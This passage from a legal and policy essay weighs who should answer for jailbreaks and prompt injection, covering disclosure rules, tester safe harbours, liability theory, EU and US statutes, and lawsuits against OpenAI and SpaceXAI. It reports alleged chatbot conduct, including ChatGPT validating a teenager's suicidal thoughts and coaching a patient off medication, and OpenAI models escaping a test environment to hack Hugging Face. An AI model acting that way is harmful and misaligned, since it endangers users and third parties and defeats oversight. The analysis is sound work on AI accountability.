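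Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore suggest that NDAs should permanently cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They also want exceptions for reports to governments and other affected developers. In the example, the researcher could tell the public on day 30 that two companies had blocked a serious jailbreak and one had not replied. That would press the third company to act without giving criminals the prompt. Her statement would still reveal which model to attack, so she would have to leave out any clue to the technique.

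### Legal protection for testers

A person who tests a model without an invitation usually has to ask for forbidden material, which breaks the developer's rules. The developer may close her account or, in principle, sue her. Many software companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue people who test in good faith and follow set rules. Meta's, for example, requires testers not to violate anyone's privacy and to comply fully with the programme's terms.

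Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the security programmes that include the promises. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for many companies, lists general and AI safe harbours separately in its records. Its record of a programme that Anthropic has since closed marks the general safe harbour as present but leaves the AI entry blank. The blank entry doesn't mean that Anthropic refused AI protection, but it would do little to reassure a cautious tester.

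Developers have good reason not to protect everyone who claims to be testing, since real attackers have used the same claim to get past safeguards. A safe harbour would be easier to defend if testers registered first and used marked accounts. Anthropic already does something like this for accepted bounty participants, who may use their free access only for authorised testing. Open registration would extend the same protection to people a company hasn't invited, though checking their identities would take staff time.

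### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's larger proposal is an independent clearing house that would accept reports all year. It would check who the finders were, grade each jailbreak against a common rubric and bring in specialists to judge dangerous answers. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and the jailbreak would stay secret for a limited period. Afterwards it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund supplied by the developers, and report how long each company took to fix its models.

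Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has received reports of software flaws and coordinated fixes between companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems into the Center's existing process. People who find a flaw can use it instead of searching for the right contact at every company. The project is still early, and developers can ignore the reports.

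A clearing house would hold working jailbreaks for many models, which would make it a valuable target for spies and criminals. Developers would also fund the bounties, so they could punish the organisation for high ratings by withholding money unless they had committed it in advance. Notifying governments and companies at the same time could discourage companies from cooperating. After the Fable 5 suspension, a company might fear that a report would bring restrictions before it had time to respond. Grading the jailbreak before notifying anyone would reduce that risk but delay the fix.

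Shared records would also let staff count how often different people independently reported the same technique, as Ozment did with Microsoft's flaws. This would help them estimate how likely criminals are to find it too. Public programmes would give better data than private ones, since a small group of invited testers may think alike.

Developers already have a more limited way of warning one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an information-sharing agreement from March 2025, a progress update on threats and vulnerabilities from February 2026, and a paper on sharing and incident response from May. A jailbreak reported to OpenAI could reach Google through this agreement, even though Google's programme doesn't accept jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement routinely and publish how much they use it.

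The agreement's value is also limited by the Forum's membership, which does not include SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer. A warning shared among members may therefore not reach SpaceXAI, which makes Grok 4.5, the model FAR.AI found cheapest to break.

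## Arguments for placing responsibility on developers, deployers or users

A better channel for reporting jailbreaks would not oblige developers to act on the reports. Whether they should have a duty to act depends partly on who deserves the blame for a harm and partly on who can prevent it, and these may be different people. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get ransomware and uses it on a former employer is to blame for the attack, but nobody can rely on that person to prevent it.

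### The case for a duty on developers

Only the developer can retrain a hosted model or its classifiers. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) says that only the developer of a leading model can take primary responsibility for certain tasks, including making it resistant to jailbreaks and prompt injections and monitoring for illicit requests. He takes this view even though he also wants to protect developers from many lawsuits.

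Developers also have more information than anyone else. The Future of Life Institute (2023) argued that they should bear more liability than the businesses operating their systems when the developers know things about testing and training data that those businesses may not. A developer can also see attacks across many customers. If someone tries the same jailbreak on 50 companies' assistants, the developer may see all 50 conversations, while each company sees only its own.

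Developers profit from releasing models, while strangers may bear the losses. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, would tie liability to the people who design, deploy and benefit from AI systems. It treats a failure to red-team a model and patch its jailbreaks as strong evidence that the developer did not take reasonable care. The test comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who held that leaving out a precaution is careless if

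B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Rescorla's calculation gives much the same rule for patching hosted models, but the result also depends on how much of the loss a patch prevents. Suppose a patch costs $40,000 and the expected loss without it is $100,000. If altered versions of the jailbreak would still cause 70 per cent of that loss, the patch saves only $30,000 and the developer could reasonably decide not to make it.

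A duty that depends on what developers know could discourage them from looking for risks. Legal scholars warned in 2024, AI Frontiers reports, that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks because the records could help people who later sue them. *Operational Agency* reduces this incentive by also counting it against developers if they fail to test.

Dean Ball would instead reward developers for taking care. They could choose oversight by government-authorised private bodies. Developers that met a higher standard would gain protection from compensation claims when customers misuse their models. But a developer with this protection would have less reason to fix a jailbreak that the standard did not cover, so the private bodies would have to update the standard as attackers changed their methods.

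### The cheapest cost avoider

Many arguments about responsibility use the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the cheapest cost avoider. Liability for negligence depends on whether someone should have prevented an accident. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed instead placing liability on the party in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. That party pays even if it was not careless, so it has a reason to take every precaution that is worth the money.

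Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, describe a case in which a Venetian court held the education authorities liable after a girl fell against the glass wall of a school gym. The school could have used unbreakable glass, and insurance or higher charges could have spread the cost, whereas the girl could have protected herself only by missing the class. Someone whose only protection against prompt injection is to stop using an email assistant is in much the same position.

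Suppose 1,000 businesses offer an email assistant built on one developer's model, and 500,000 people use it. Prompt injections cause losses of $20 million a year. The developer could spend $2 million hunting for weaknesses and patching them. Each business could spend $5,000 limiting what its assistant can do, and each user could spend an hour a year, valued at $20, checking messages. The table uses invented figures for how well these precautions work.

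| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Share of losses prevented | Remaining losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 0% | $20 million | $20 million |
| Developer | $2 million | 60% | $8 million | $10 million |
| Deployers | $5 million | 70% | $6 million | $11 million |
| Users | $10 million | 20% | $16 million | $26 million |
| Developer and deployers | $7 million | 88% | $2.4 million | $9.4 million |

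The developer is the cheapest cost avoider here, while users' checks cost more than the losses they prevent. But the total cost is lowest when deployers also act, because their limits stop some attacks that the developer's patches miss. If the developer had to pay for every loss, deployers would have no financial reason to add those limits unless their contracts required it.

The cheapest cost avoider can change with the type of harm. Suppose the losses come from assistants sending out confidential files, and only each business knows which of its files are confidential. If the developer's work prevents only 5 per cent of these losses, it spends $2 million to save $1 million, and the deployers are the cheapest cost avoiders.

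Researchers are similarly divided over real cases. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic analyses tend to favour placing liability on developers, especially when models are more autonomous or developers know much more than the businesses using the models. Writing for the Cato Institute in 2024, Jack Solowey argued the opposite for violations of securities law, because a financial firm that uses a general-purpose model has its own compliance staff and is far more likely than the developer to know how to avoid breaking the rules. Both views can be right. The firm may know more about securities law, but a jailbreak usually exploits a weakness in the model, which the developer understands better.

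### The attacker as the wrongdoer

A user who jailbreaks a model to cause harm could avoid that harm at no cost by not attacking. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, holds that the cheapest-avoider principle may therefore place responsibility on the user in cases of intentional misuse. Holding users liable also lets developers release general-purpose tools without paying for every abuse of them.

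However, Calabresi's test also requires that the party act on the comparison, and an attacker who doesn't expect to pay has little reason to do so. Suppose he can gain $10,000 by causing $100,000 of harm, with a 5 per cent chance that a court makes him pay for all of it. His expected penalty is only $5,000, so he goes ahead. *Mapping AI Policy* notes that attackers can hide behind anonymous accounts and foreign servers, and that penalties come too late when the harm is irreversible. Blaming the attacker is therefore compatible with requiring the developer to make the attack harder.

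A developer might still argue that a user who jailbreaks a model breaks the chain of causation between the model and the harm. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), the developer would have to prove who the user was and that he had jailbroken the model, and possibly that its own safeguards were sufficient. If it had to prove all three, the dispute would again be about whether it had done enough.

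### Attackers who can go elsewhere

Van hamme argued in *Jailbreaking*, a post on a security company's blog, that jailbreaks gave people little information they could not get from search engines, textbooks or online communities. He also expected attackers to take the easiest route, which may be to download an open-weight model whose safeguards someone has already removed. If he is right, a patch costs the developer money and inconveniences users without protecting many people.

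Van hamme himself said the low stakes were temporary, and models have since become much more capable. The espionage group that used Claude in 2025 wanted it less for information than to do work, which a textbook can't do.

A stronger objection is that attackers can switch to other models. Suppose 100 attackers would each cause $10,000 of harm with a jailbroken leading model. After a patch, ten find another jailbreak, 20 give up, and 70 switch to an open-weight model with which each causes $4,000 of harm. The total falls from $1 million to $380,000, a reduction of 62 per cent. If the open-weight model improves until each of the 70 can cause $9,000 of harm with it, the total falls only to $730,000, a reduction of 27 per cent.

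The evidence suggests that safeguards push some misuse, but not all of it, to less protected models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, though highly motivated attackers remain a concern. The hackers whose chat logs Cisco's Talos group studied mostly used closed models, even though they could have downloaded open ones. But the operator of the unauthorised platform for biologists did use more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

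Some attackers may use both a weaker model without safeguards and a stronger one with them. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that attackers have access to both. Protecting the stronger model still helps if the weaker one can't do the whole job. According to the paper, open-weight models had been at least six months behind the leading closed ones, but the gap was closing.

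The risk of pushing activity towards less scrupulous providers is also a reason to apply the same duty to as many developers as possible. *Mapping AI Policy* warns that this may happen when rules bind only established companies and new ones can enter the market easily. But the developer of an open-weight model can't patch copies of it after release, so the duty would have to apply when the developer decides what to release. Dean Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of leading open models probably outweighed their added risks, but said this could change.

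*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) would place liability for an adapted open model mainly on the business that adapts it. This gives a legitimate business a reason to add safeguards but does little about a criminal who runs the model at home.

### Honest users and limited staff

Patches also restrict people who have done nothing wrong. Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* gives the example of a safeguard that might block students' questions about nuclear physics. If a developer has to pay for successful jailbreaks but not for blocked questions, it will tend to block too much. The Hand formula avoids this if B includes the burden on those students. Better classifiers can also reduce the number of harmless questions blocked, as Anthropic's biology update did.

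Placing responsibility on users can also restrict legitimate research. *Mapping AI Policy* warns that journalists may stop probing models for bias if they fear lawsuits. A penalty for jailbreaking would therefore need to distinguish testing a model from using it to cause harm.

*Assume Breach When Building AI Apps*, a 2024 commentary in Dark Reading, casts doubt on the value of collecting jailbreaks. A public hacking event in 2023 reportedly gathered more than 17,000 conversations containing jailbreaks, but people kept finding new ones about as fast as before. This is weak evidence against patching, because a collection helps only if developers act on it. If they block the most dangerous jailbreaks, harm can fall even while hobbyists keep finding trivial ones.

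Staff time is a more serious limit. Suppose a team receives 500 reports a year, of which ten are serious, and can patch 50. If it handles reports in random order, it will fix about one serious jailbreak, but if it grades them first, it can fix all ten and 40 others. A duty to patch every jailbreak could keep the team from setting priorities, so a better rule would require it to quickly grade every report and fix the serious jailbreaks.

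### Deployers and the "assume breach" position

The Dark Reading commentary advises businesses to assume that someone will jailbreak their AI applications. It compares an AI agent to an expert who defrauded a previous employer but whose skills the business needs. It recommends giving the agent only the access it needs and monitoring it, so that staff can respond quickly when something goes wrong.

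A bank could apply this advice by having ordinary software identify each customer and give the assistant only that customer's records. If the assistant had access to a million customers' records, one jailbreak might expose them all. Under this limit, a customer who jailbreaks the assistant gets only information about his own account. The bank could also cap total daily transfers at $2,000 and require staff to approve every transfer above $500. The software enforces these limits outside the model, so no prompt can remove them.

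The bank is better placed than the developer to set such limits because it knows which transfers are normal. Timothy Bates, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Michigan-Flint, told Communications of the ACM that businesses should run their own proxies, programs that filter traffic between their staff and AI systems. A small business may not have the expertise to do this. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* proposes making developers and deployers jointly liable for reducing the risk of attacks, partly because quick fixes may require them to work together.

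"Assume breach" concedes that built-in safeguards are not adequate on their own when a failure would do serious harm. Dark Reading goes further, claiming that online communities jailbreak every new model, usually within minutes. That is too pessimistic about universal jailbreaks of the best-protected models. FAR.AI found none in two of the four models it tested, though an attacker may need only a narrow jailbreak.

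Built-in safeguards and deployers' limits reduce losses more together than either does alone. Suppose attackers succeed against the bank's assistant 100 times a year and take $50,000 each time, for a total of $5 million. Better safeguards that cut the number of successes to ten would reduce the total to $500,000. Limits that cut each loss to $2,000 would reduce the total to $200,000. With both, the bank would lose $20,000.

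Restricting a chatbot's access to data and tools doesn't help when the answer itself is dangerous, such as working ransomware or instructions for a weapon, because the attacker can use it anywhere. *Mapping AI Policy* recommends improving possible victims' defences where that can be done, but accepts that restricting attackers may be the only option for some harms. The case for a developer's duty is strongest here. When the developer also runs the chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it has the deployer's responsibilities as well.

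### Attackers, victims and people at risk

Unlike users who jailbreak a chatbot to get ransomware, victims of prompt injection have done nothing wrong. They may still be able to take some precautions, especially if they run the model on their own devices. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) suggests scanning local documents for malicious instructions. But it would be unreasonable to hold them responsible for finding instructions that an attacker has hidden.

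A user who jailbreaks a chatbot may also be the person its safeguards should protect, such as a child or someone in crisis. A teenager in crisis, for example, may reword a refused question until the chatbot answers it, which is technically a jailbreak. She could have stopped at no financial cost, but she is not the cheapest cost avoider under Calabresi's test, because she may be unable to weigh the risks and act on the result.

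*Mapping AI Policy* describes duties for deployers that fit such cases better. Age-appropriate design can protect children without relying on their parents to supervise them, and session limits and break reminders can help people who can't limit their use through willpower alone. But deployers have to know which users need these protections, and checking everyone's age can be unreliable and intrusive.

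The roles can also overlap. A 15-year-old who uses a jailbroken chatbot to attack his school's network may deserve less blame than an adult would, but the school needs just as much protection from him.

No rule that places all responsibility on one party works well in all these cases. If users were responsible for everything they or their agents did, the teenager would lose her protection and the email user would be held responsible for an attack on himself. If developers were responsible for everything, the bank would have less reason to limit its assistant. If deployers were, a small shop would be responsible for a weakness in a model it cannot retrain.

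*Mapping AI Policy* suggests joint and several liability for material that is harmful in any context, such as images of child sexual abuse. A victim could then claim the whole loss from any responsible company in the production chain. This makes compensation more likely, but a company with plenty of money may have to pay for the failures of one that has none.

One rule could cover all the cases by requiring each party to take the precautions that are worth their cost, given what that party knows and controls. Under this rule, the attacker would have to stop, the developer would have to fix serious jailbreaks, and the bank would have to limit its assistant's access, while the teenager might not have to do anything. But courts would have to estimate the costs and benefits in each case, and Calabresi wanted to make one party liable largely to spare them that work.

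## How contracts, statutes and courts divide responsibility

No single legal rule divides responsibility for prompt hacking. Developers' contracts put most of the risk on users and deployers. Recent statutes require the largest developers to publish safety plans or report serious incidents, and the European Union also requires them to test their models against attacks. None of these laws sets a deadline for fixing a particular jailbreak. Courts are still hearing cases in which an AI company blames the user for getting past its safeguards.

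### What users and deployers agree to

OpenAI's 2025 terms of use forbid users to bypass the company's safety measures. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy bans jailbreaking and prompt injection aimed at harmful output, unless Anthropic has authorised them. Google's policy on generative AI bans manipulating a model to get around its safety filters. As AI Frontiers points out, such rules also apply to well-meaning researchers.

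Deployers take on further duties. If a business uses Claude to give consumers legal, medical or financial advice, Anthropic requires it to have a qualified professional review the answers. OpenAI's business terms make deployers cover third-party claims over the applications they build.

The companies also limit what they will pay. OpenAI provides its service "as is" and caps its liability to a user at $100 or the fees paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is more. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 under the contract, even if a prompt injection emptied their bank account. Consumer law in many countries overrides such limits, especially for death and injury.

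A contract also cannot bind people who never agreed to it. If a man jailbreaks a chatbot to get ransomware and attacks his former employer, the developer can close his account, but the employer never agreed to the developer's terms, so they don't limit whom it can sue.

*AI Terms of Use* (2025) raises the more basic question of whether someone who doesn't own a thing can restrict how others use it. People who think in terms of information and intellectual property are more inclined to say no. The question matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't enforce its terms by closing a user's account. If copyright doesn't cover a model's parameters, the licence may bind the person who accepted it but not someone who got a copy from that person.

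### What the new statutes require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

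The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Developers that sign it promise safeguards that can withstand adversarial pressure, and the chapter gives jailbreaking as an example of such pressure.

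California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach but allows less time to report an incident.

| | Hunting for jailbreaks | Patching them | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
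| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adversarial testing required | Must reduce systemic risks; no deadline for a particular jailbreak | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Testing must cover the safeguards | Safeguards must withstand jailbreaking | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | As the developer's own framework provides | As the developer's own framework provides | Framework, plus critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
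| New York RAISE Act | As the developer's own framework provides | As the developer's own framework provides | Framework, plus critical incidents within 72 hours |

Suppose a researcher shows a developer a universal jailbreak for biology that nobody has used to cause harm. In the EU, the developer has to consider the jailbreak when reducing the model's risks, but doesn't have to file an incident report, because a serious incident requires actual harm. California doesn't require a report either. It can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking the developer's own framework, so whether a fine is possible depends on what the developer promised. A company that promised to start work on severe jailbreaks within 24 hours could be in breach on the second day, but a breach would be much harder to prove if the company had only promised to respond "in a reasonable time".

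Even a clear duty to test leaves room for argument about the results. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, note that the Act does not specify which technical tests count as meaningful evidence. They tested 18 models on existing questions, presented in reworded forms and in simulated working situations. Scoring each question by a model's worst answer instead of its average lowered safety scores by 14 to 37 points. A developer could therefore cite the average score while a regulator cites the worst-case score from the same test.

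### Missing updates under Europe's product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. Article 11 of the directive removes this defence if the defect is the lack of a software update that was needed for safety and within the maker's control. A hosted model remains under its developer's control, so a developer that left a dangerous jailbreak unpatched could not simply argue that the model was safe at launch. Courts have not yet decided whether a retrained classifier counts as a necessary update.

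The directive also limits how far a company can blame an attacker. Under Article 13, the company's liability isn't reduced when a third party's act contributed to the damage, but it can be reduced or eliminated if the injured person was at fault. A victim of prompt injection would therefore have a much stronger claim than a user who jailbroke a model and hurt himself by following its answer. Contract terms cannot exclude this liability.

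Many losses from prompt hacking nevertheless fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the destruction of personal data, but not purely financial loss or damage to a company's data. A family could claim if an injected instruction made an assistant delete their photographs, but not if it made the assistant send money to a thief. The employer whose files the ransomware encrypted could not claim either. For these uncovered losses, victims would need another legal basis, such as negligence.

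Changing a product can move responsibility to the deployer. Under the directive, a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as its maker. The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3502* (2026), as introduced, would do much the same. It would also treat a deployer as the developer if the deployer caused the harm by intentionally misusing the product contrary to an express warranty.

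### Foreseeable misuse

American courts have long dealt with products that people misuse. In a negligence case, the person suing must show that the defendant's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. A criminal's deliberate act can break that chain of causation, but usually not when the defendant should have guarded against that crime. For example, a hotel that leaves its master keys on the front desk can still be liable if a burglar uses them.

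Product liability has a similar rule. Carmakers have to design for crashes because crashes are foreseeable, even though nobody buys a car to crash it. Under California's standard jury instructions, a maker can escape liability by blaming misuse only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the compensation. If a jury puts the loss at $1 million and the user's share of the fault at 40 per cent, the maker pays $600,000.

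Developers will struggle to argue that jailbreaking in general is unforeseeable, because they train their models against it and forbid it in their terms, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay people to find jailbreaks. They can more plausibly argue that they could not have foreseen a particular technique, or what a particular user would do with the answer.

To win a case, a plaintiff must show that the harm was foreseeable and that the developer had a reasonable way to prevent it. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication before she died. Their complaint reads, "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed." To support this, they point out that OpenAI's published rules do not let users override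 the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but give less authority to the guidance against regulated medical advice.

The comparison shows that OpenAI could have written a stricter rule, but not how well that rule would have worked or how it would have affected other users. OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week, so a stricter rule that wrongly refused 1 per cent of them would turn away more than three million people a week. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI had not answered them in court when the article appeared. A spokesperson said that Wan had used a model the company has since discontinued.

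### Raine v. OpenAI

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts and encouraged him to take his own life, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In a court filing that November, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot.

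According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI's lawyers say that ChatGPT directed the teenager to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past its warnings. They also rely on the company's usage policies, which, as PC Gamer reports, prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family blames OpenAI for releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

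OpenAI is in effect arguing that Adam jailbroke ChatGPT. The hundred or more referrals help the company show that it had safeguards and they responded to him. But they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger, so the family can ask why the conversations continued. If he did disguise his intentions, a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI should have expected a teenager in crisis to do so.

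No court has ruled on this defence. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) includes Raine in a group of similar cases, initially 12, so that one judge can handle them together. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the suits as applying traditional product liability theories to a new technology. Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* shows that in December 2026 the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

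### When the victim is a third party

The cases over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 concern harm to people other than the user. Survivors and victims' families say that ChatGPT helped the accused gunman. The complaint by one victim's widow is about monitoring, not a jailbreak. She alleges that ChatGPT "either defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never designed by OpenAI to recognise the threat.

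Curley (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* that OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that OpenAI also argued that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product.

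If the court accepts the last argument, the plaintiffs will lose their product liability claims and have to rely on others, such as negligence, which would require them to prove that OpenAI was careless. The EU's directive, by contrast, counts software as a product. The argument about factual information is stronger when the facts are easy to find elsewhere, and weaker when the model plans, advises or encourages. The plaintiffs have since amended their claims. In November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the new versions too, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

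### The New York Times and Grok

Companies have also blamed users in disputes that didn't involve physical harm. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and included examples of ChatGPT reproducing them almost word for word. OpenAI told the court in February 2024 that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products, and that the results had taken tens of thousands of attempts with deceptive prompts. The newspaper replied that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

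Both could be right. If the prompts were as unusual as OpenAI claimed, the examples are weak evidence of how often ordinary readers get free articles from ChatGPT. But a prompt can't make a model reproduce an article it hasn't learned, so the examples are still evidence of what the model had memorised. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some of the claims and let the main copyright claims proceed. He was deciding only whether the newspaper had alleged enough for those claims to continue.

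In early January 2026, users of the social network X got SpaceXAI's Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. Elon Musk, who runs the company, said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He later suggested that "adversarial hacking" of prompts could sometimes produce unexpected results, and that the company would fix them.

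The hacking explanation fits poorly, because many users had simply asked for the images in plain words. A company that hasn't blocked such requests can hardly blame users for getting around its safeguards. X first restricted image generation to paying users and then announced technical limits on editing pictures of real people. It could therefore change Grok's behavior within days, whereas finding and prosecuting thousands of users would have taken far longer. British and EU regulators and California's attorney general opened investigations that month.

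### Suing over promises of safety

States can partly avoid the question of misuse by suing over what a company told its customers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight coordinated suits that state attorneys general filed on 14 October. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, and point out that some guardrails are easy to circumvent. Florida sued over similar concerns in June.

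In a case like this, a jailbreak is evidence about whether the advertising was true. Blaming the user is a weaker defense, since the states are complaining that users can easily get past the safeguard. But a company could also reduce its legal risk by promising less, without making its models safer.

California sued OpenAI in November over a July attack in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No user had manipulated the models, so this was not a jailbreak, but the case depends on the same legal idea, foreseeability. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI replied that the state has singled it out for a problem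 every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

### Why a developer might avoid keeping records

Anything a developer writes about a danger can help show that it foresaw the danger. The attorney general also noted that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The eight states cite the company's admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and Wan's parents cite its published rules.

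A log of jailbreak reports could be even more damaging to the company. Suppose staff record a report, rate it as serious and then leave it for a month, during which a criminal uses the technique. The victim's lawyers can demand the log and use it to show what the company knew and when. If nobody had recorded the report, the company could more easily claim ignorance.

This can set a company's interest against the public's. Suppose that without a log there is a 10 per cent chance of a $10 million harm, and victims would have a 30 per cent chance of winning their case. The company's expected liability is $300,000. With a log, staff fix more jailbreaks and the chance of harm falls to 6 per cent, but the written evidence doubles the victims' chance of winning to 60 per cent. Expected liability rises to $360,000, even though expected harm falls from $1 million to $600,000. If the log cut the chance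 of harm to 4 per cent, expected liability would fall to $240,000 and the company would be better off keeping the log.

Ignorance gives a company limited protection, because negligence depends on what it should have known as well as on what it knew. The person who reported a jailbreak may also have kept the email, which could show that the company knew. A company that destroys records once it expects a lawsuit risks penalties from the court. No direct evidence shows that any developer has stopped logging jailbreaks to avoid liability. AI Frontiers infers this motive from legal scholarship, companies' silence and their lobbying on liability.

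Some rules make it harder for developers to benefit from not knowing about flaws in their models. Article 55 of the EU AI Act obliges developers to document their adversarial testing, so having no records would be a breach. Europe's product liability directive does not require proof of carelessness, and a court can presume that a product was defective if the maker withholds relevant evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends legal protection for good-faith testers without leaving a gap in liability.

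### The Illinois bills

Legislation can also limit the liability itself. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" caused by a frontier model if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The developer could also have met the publication requirements by agreeing to be bound by EU safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or at a computing cost of more than $100 million.

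SB 3444 would mainly have protected developers that were merely careless. Suppose a serious jailbreak report sits unread for three months and an attacker then uses the technique to cause a disaster. The victims could argue under ordinary negligence law that a reasonable company would have read its reports. Under SB 3444, they would have had to prove recklessness, which usually means knowing of a serious risk and disregarding it.

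This could have encouraged better records, because a company that logged a report and tried to fix the problem, but made a mistake, would have had less to fear from its log. But it could also have discouraged them, because an engineer's note calling an unfixed jailbreak critical would have been strong evidence of recklessness, much stronger than an unread email. The bill could therefore have rewarded a company for not looking for jailbreaks. It would not have affected a case like Raine, since it covered only large-scale harm.

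OpenAI testified in favour of the bill in April 2026, then backed away after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against it, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The bill returned to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) status page.

Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261. According to Fortune (2026), it would make developers liable if their model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death, including through self-harm. It would also set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. If "could" includes incidents that have not yet harmed anyone, a developer might have to record and report a sufficiently dangerous jailbreak before anyone used it.
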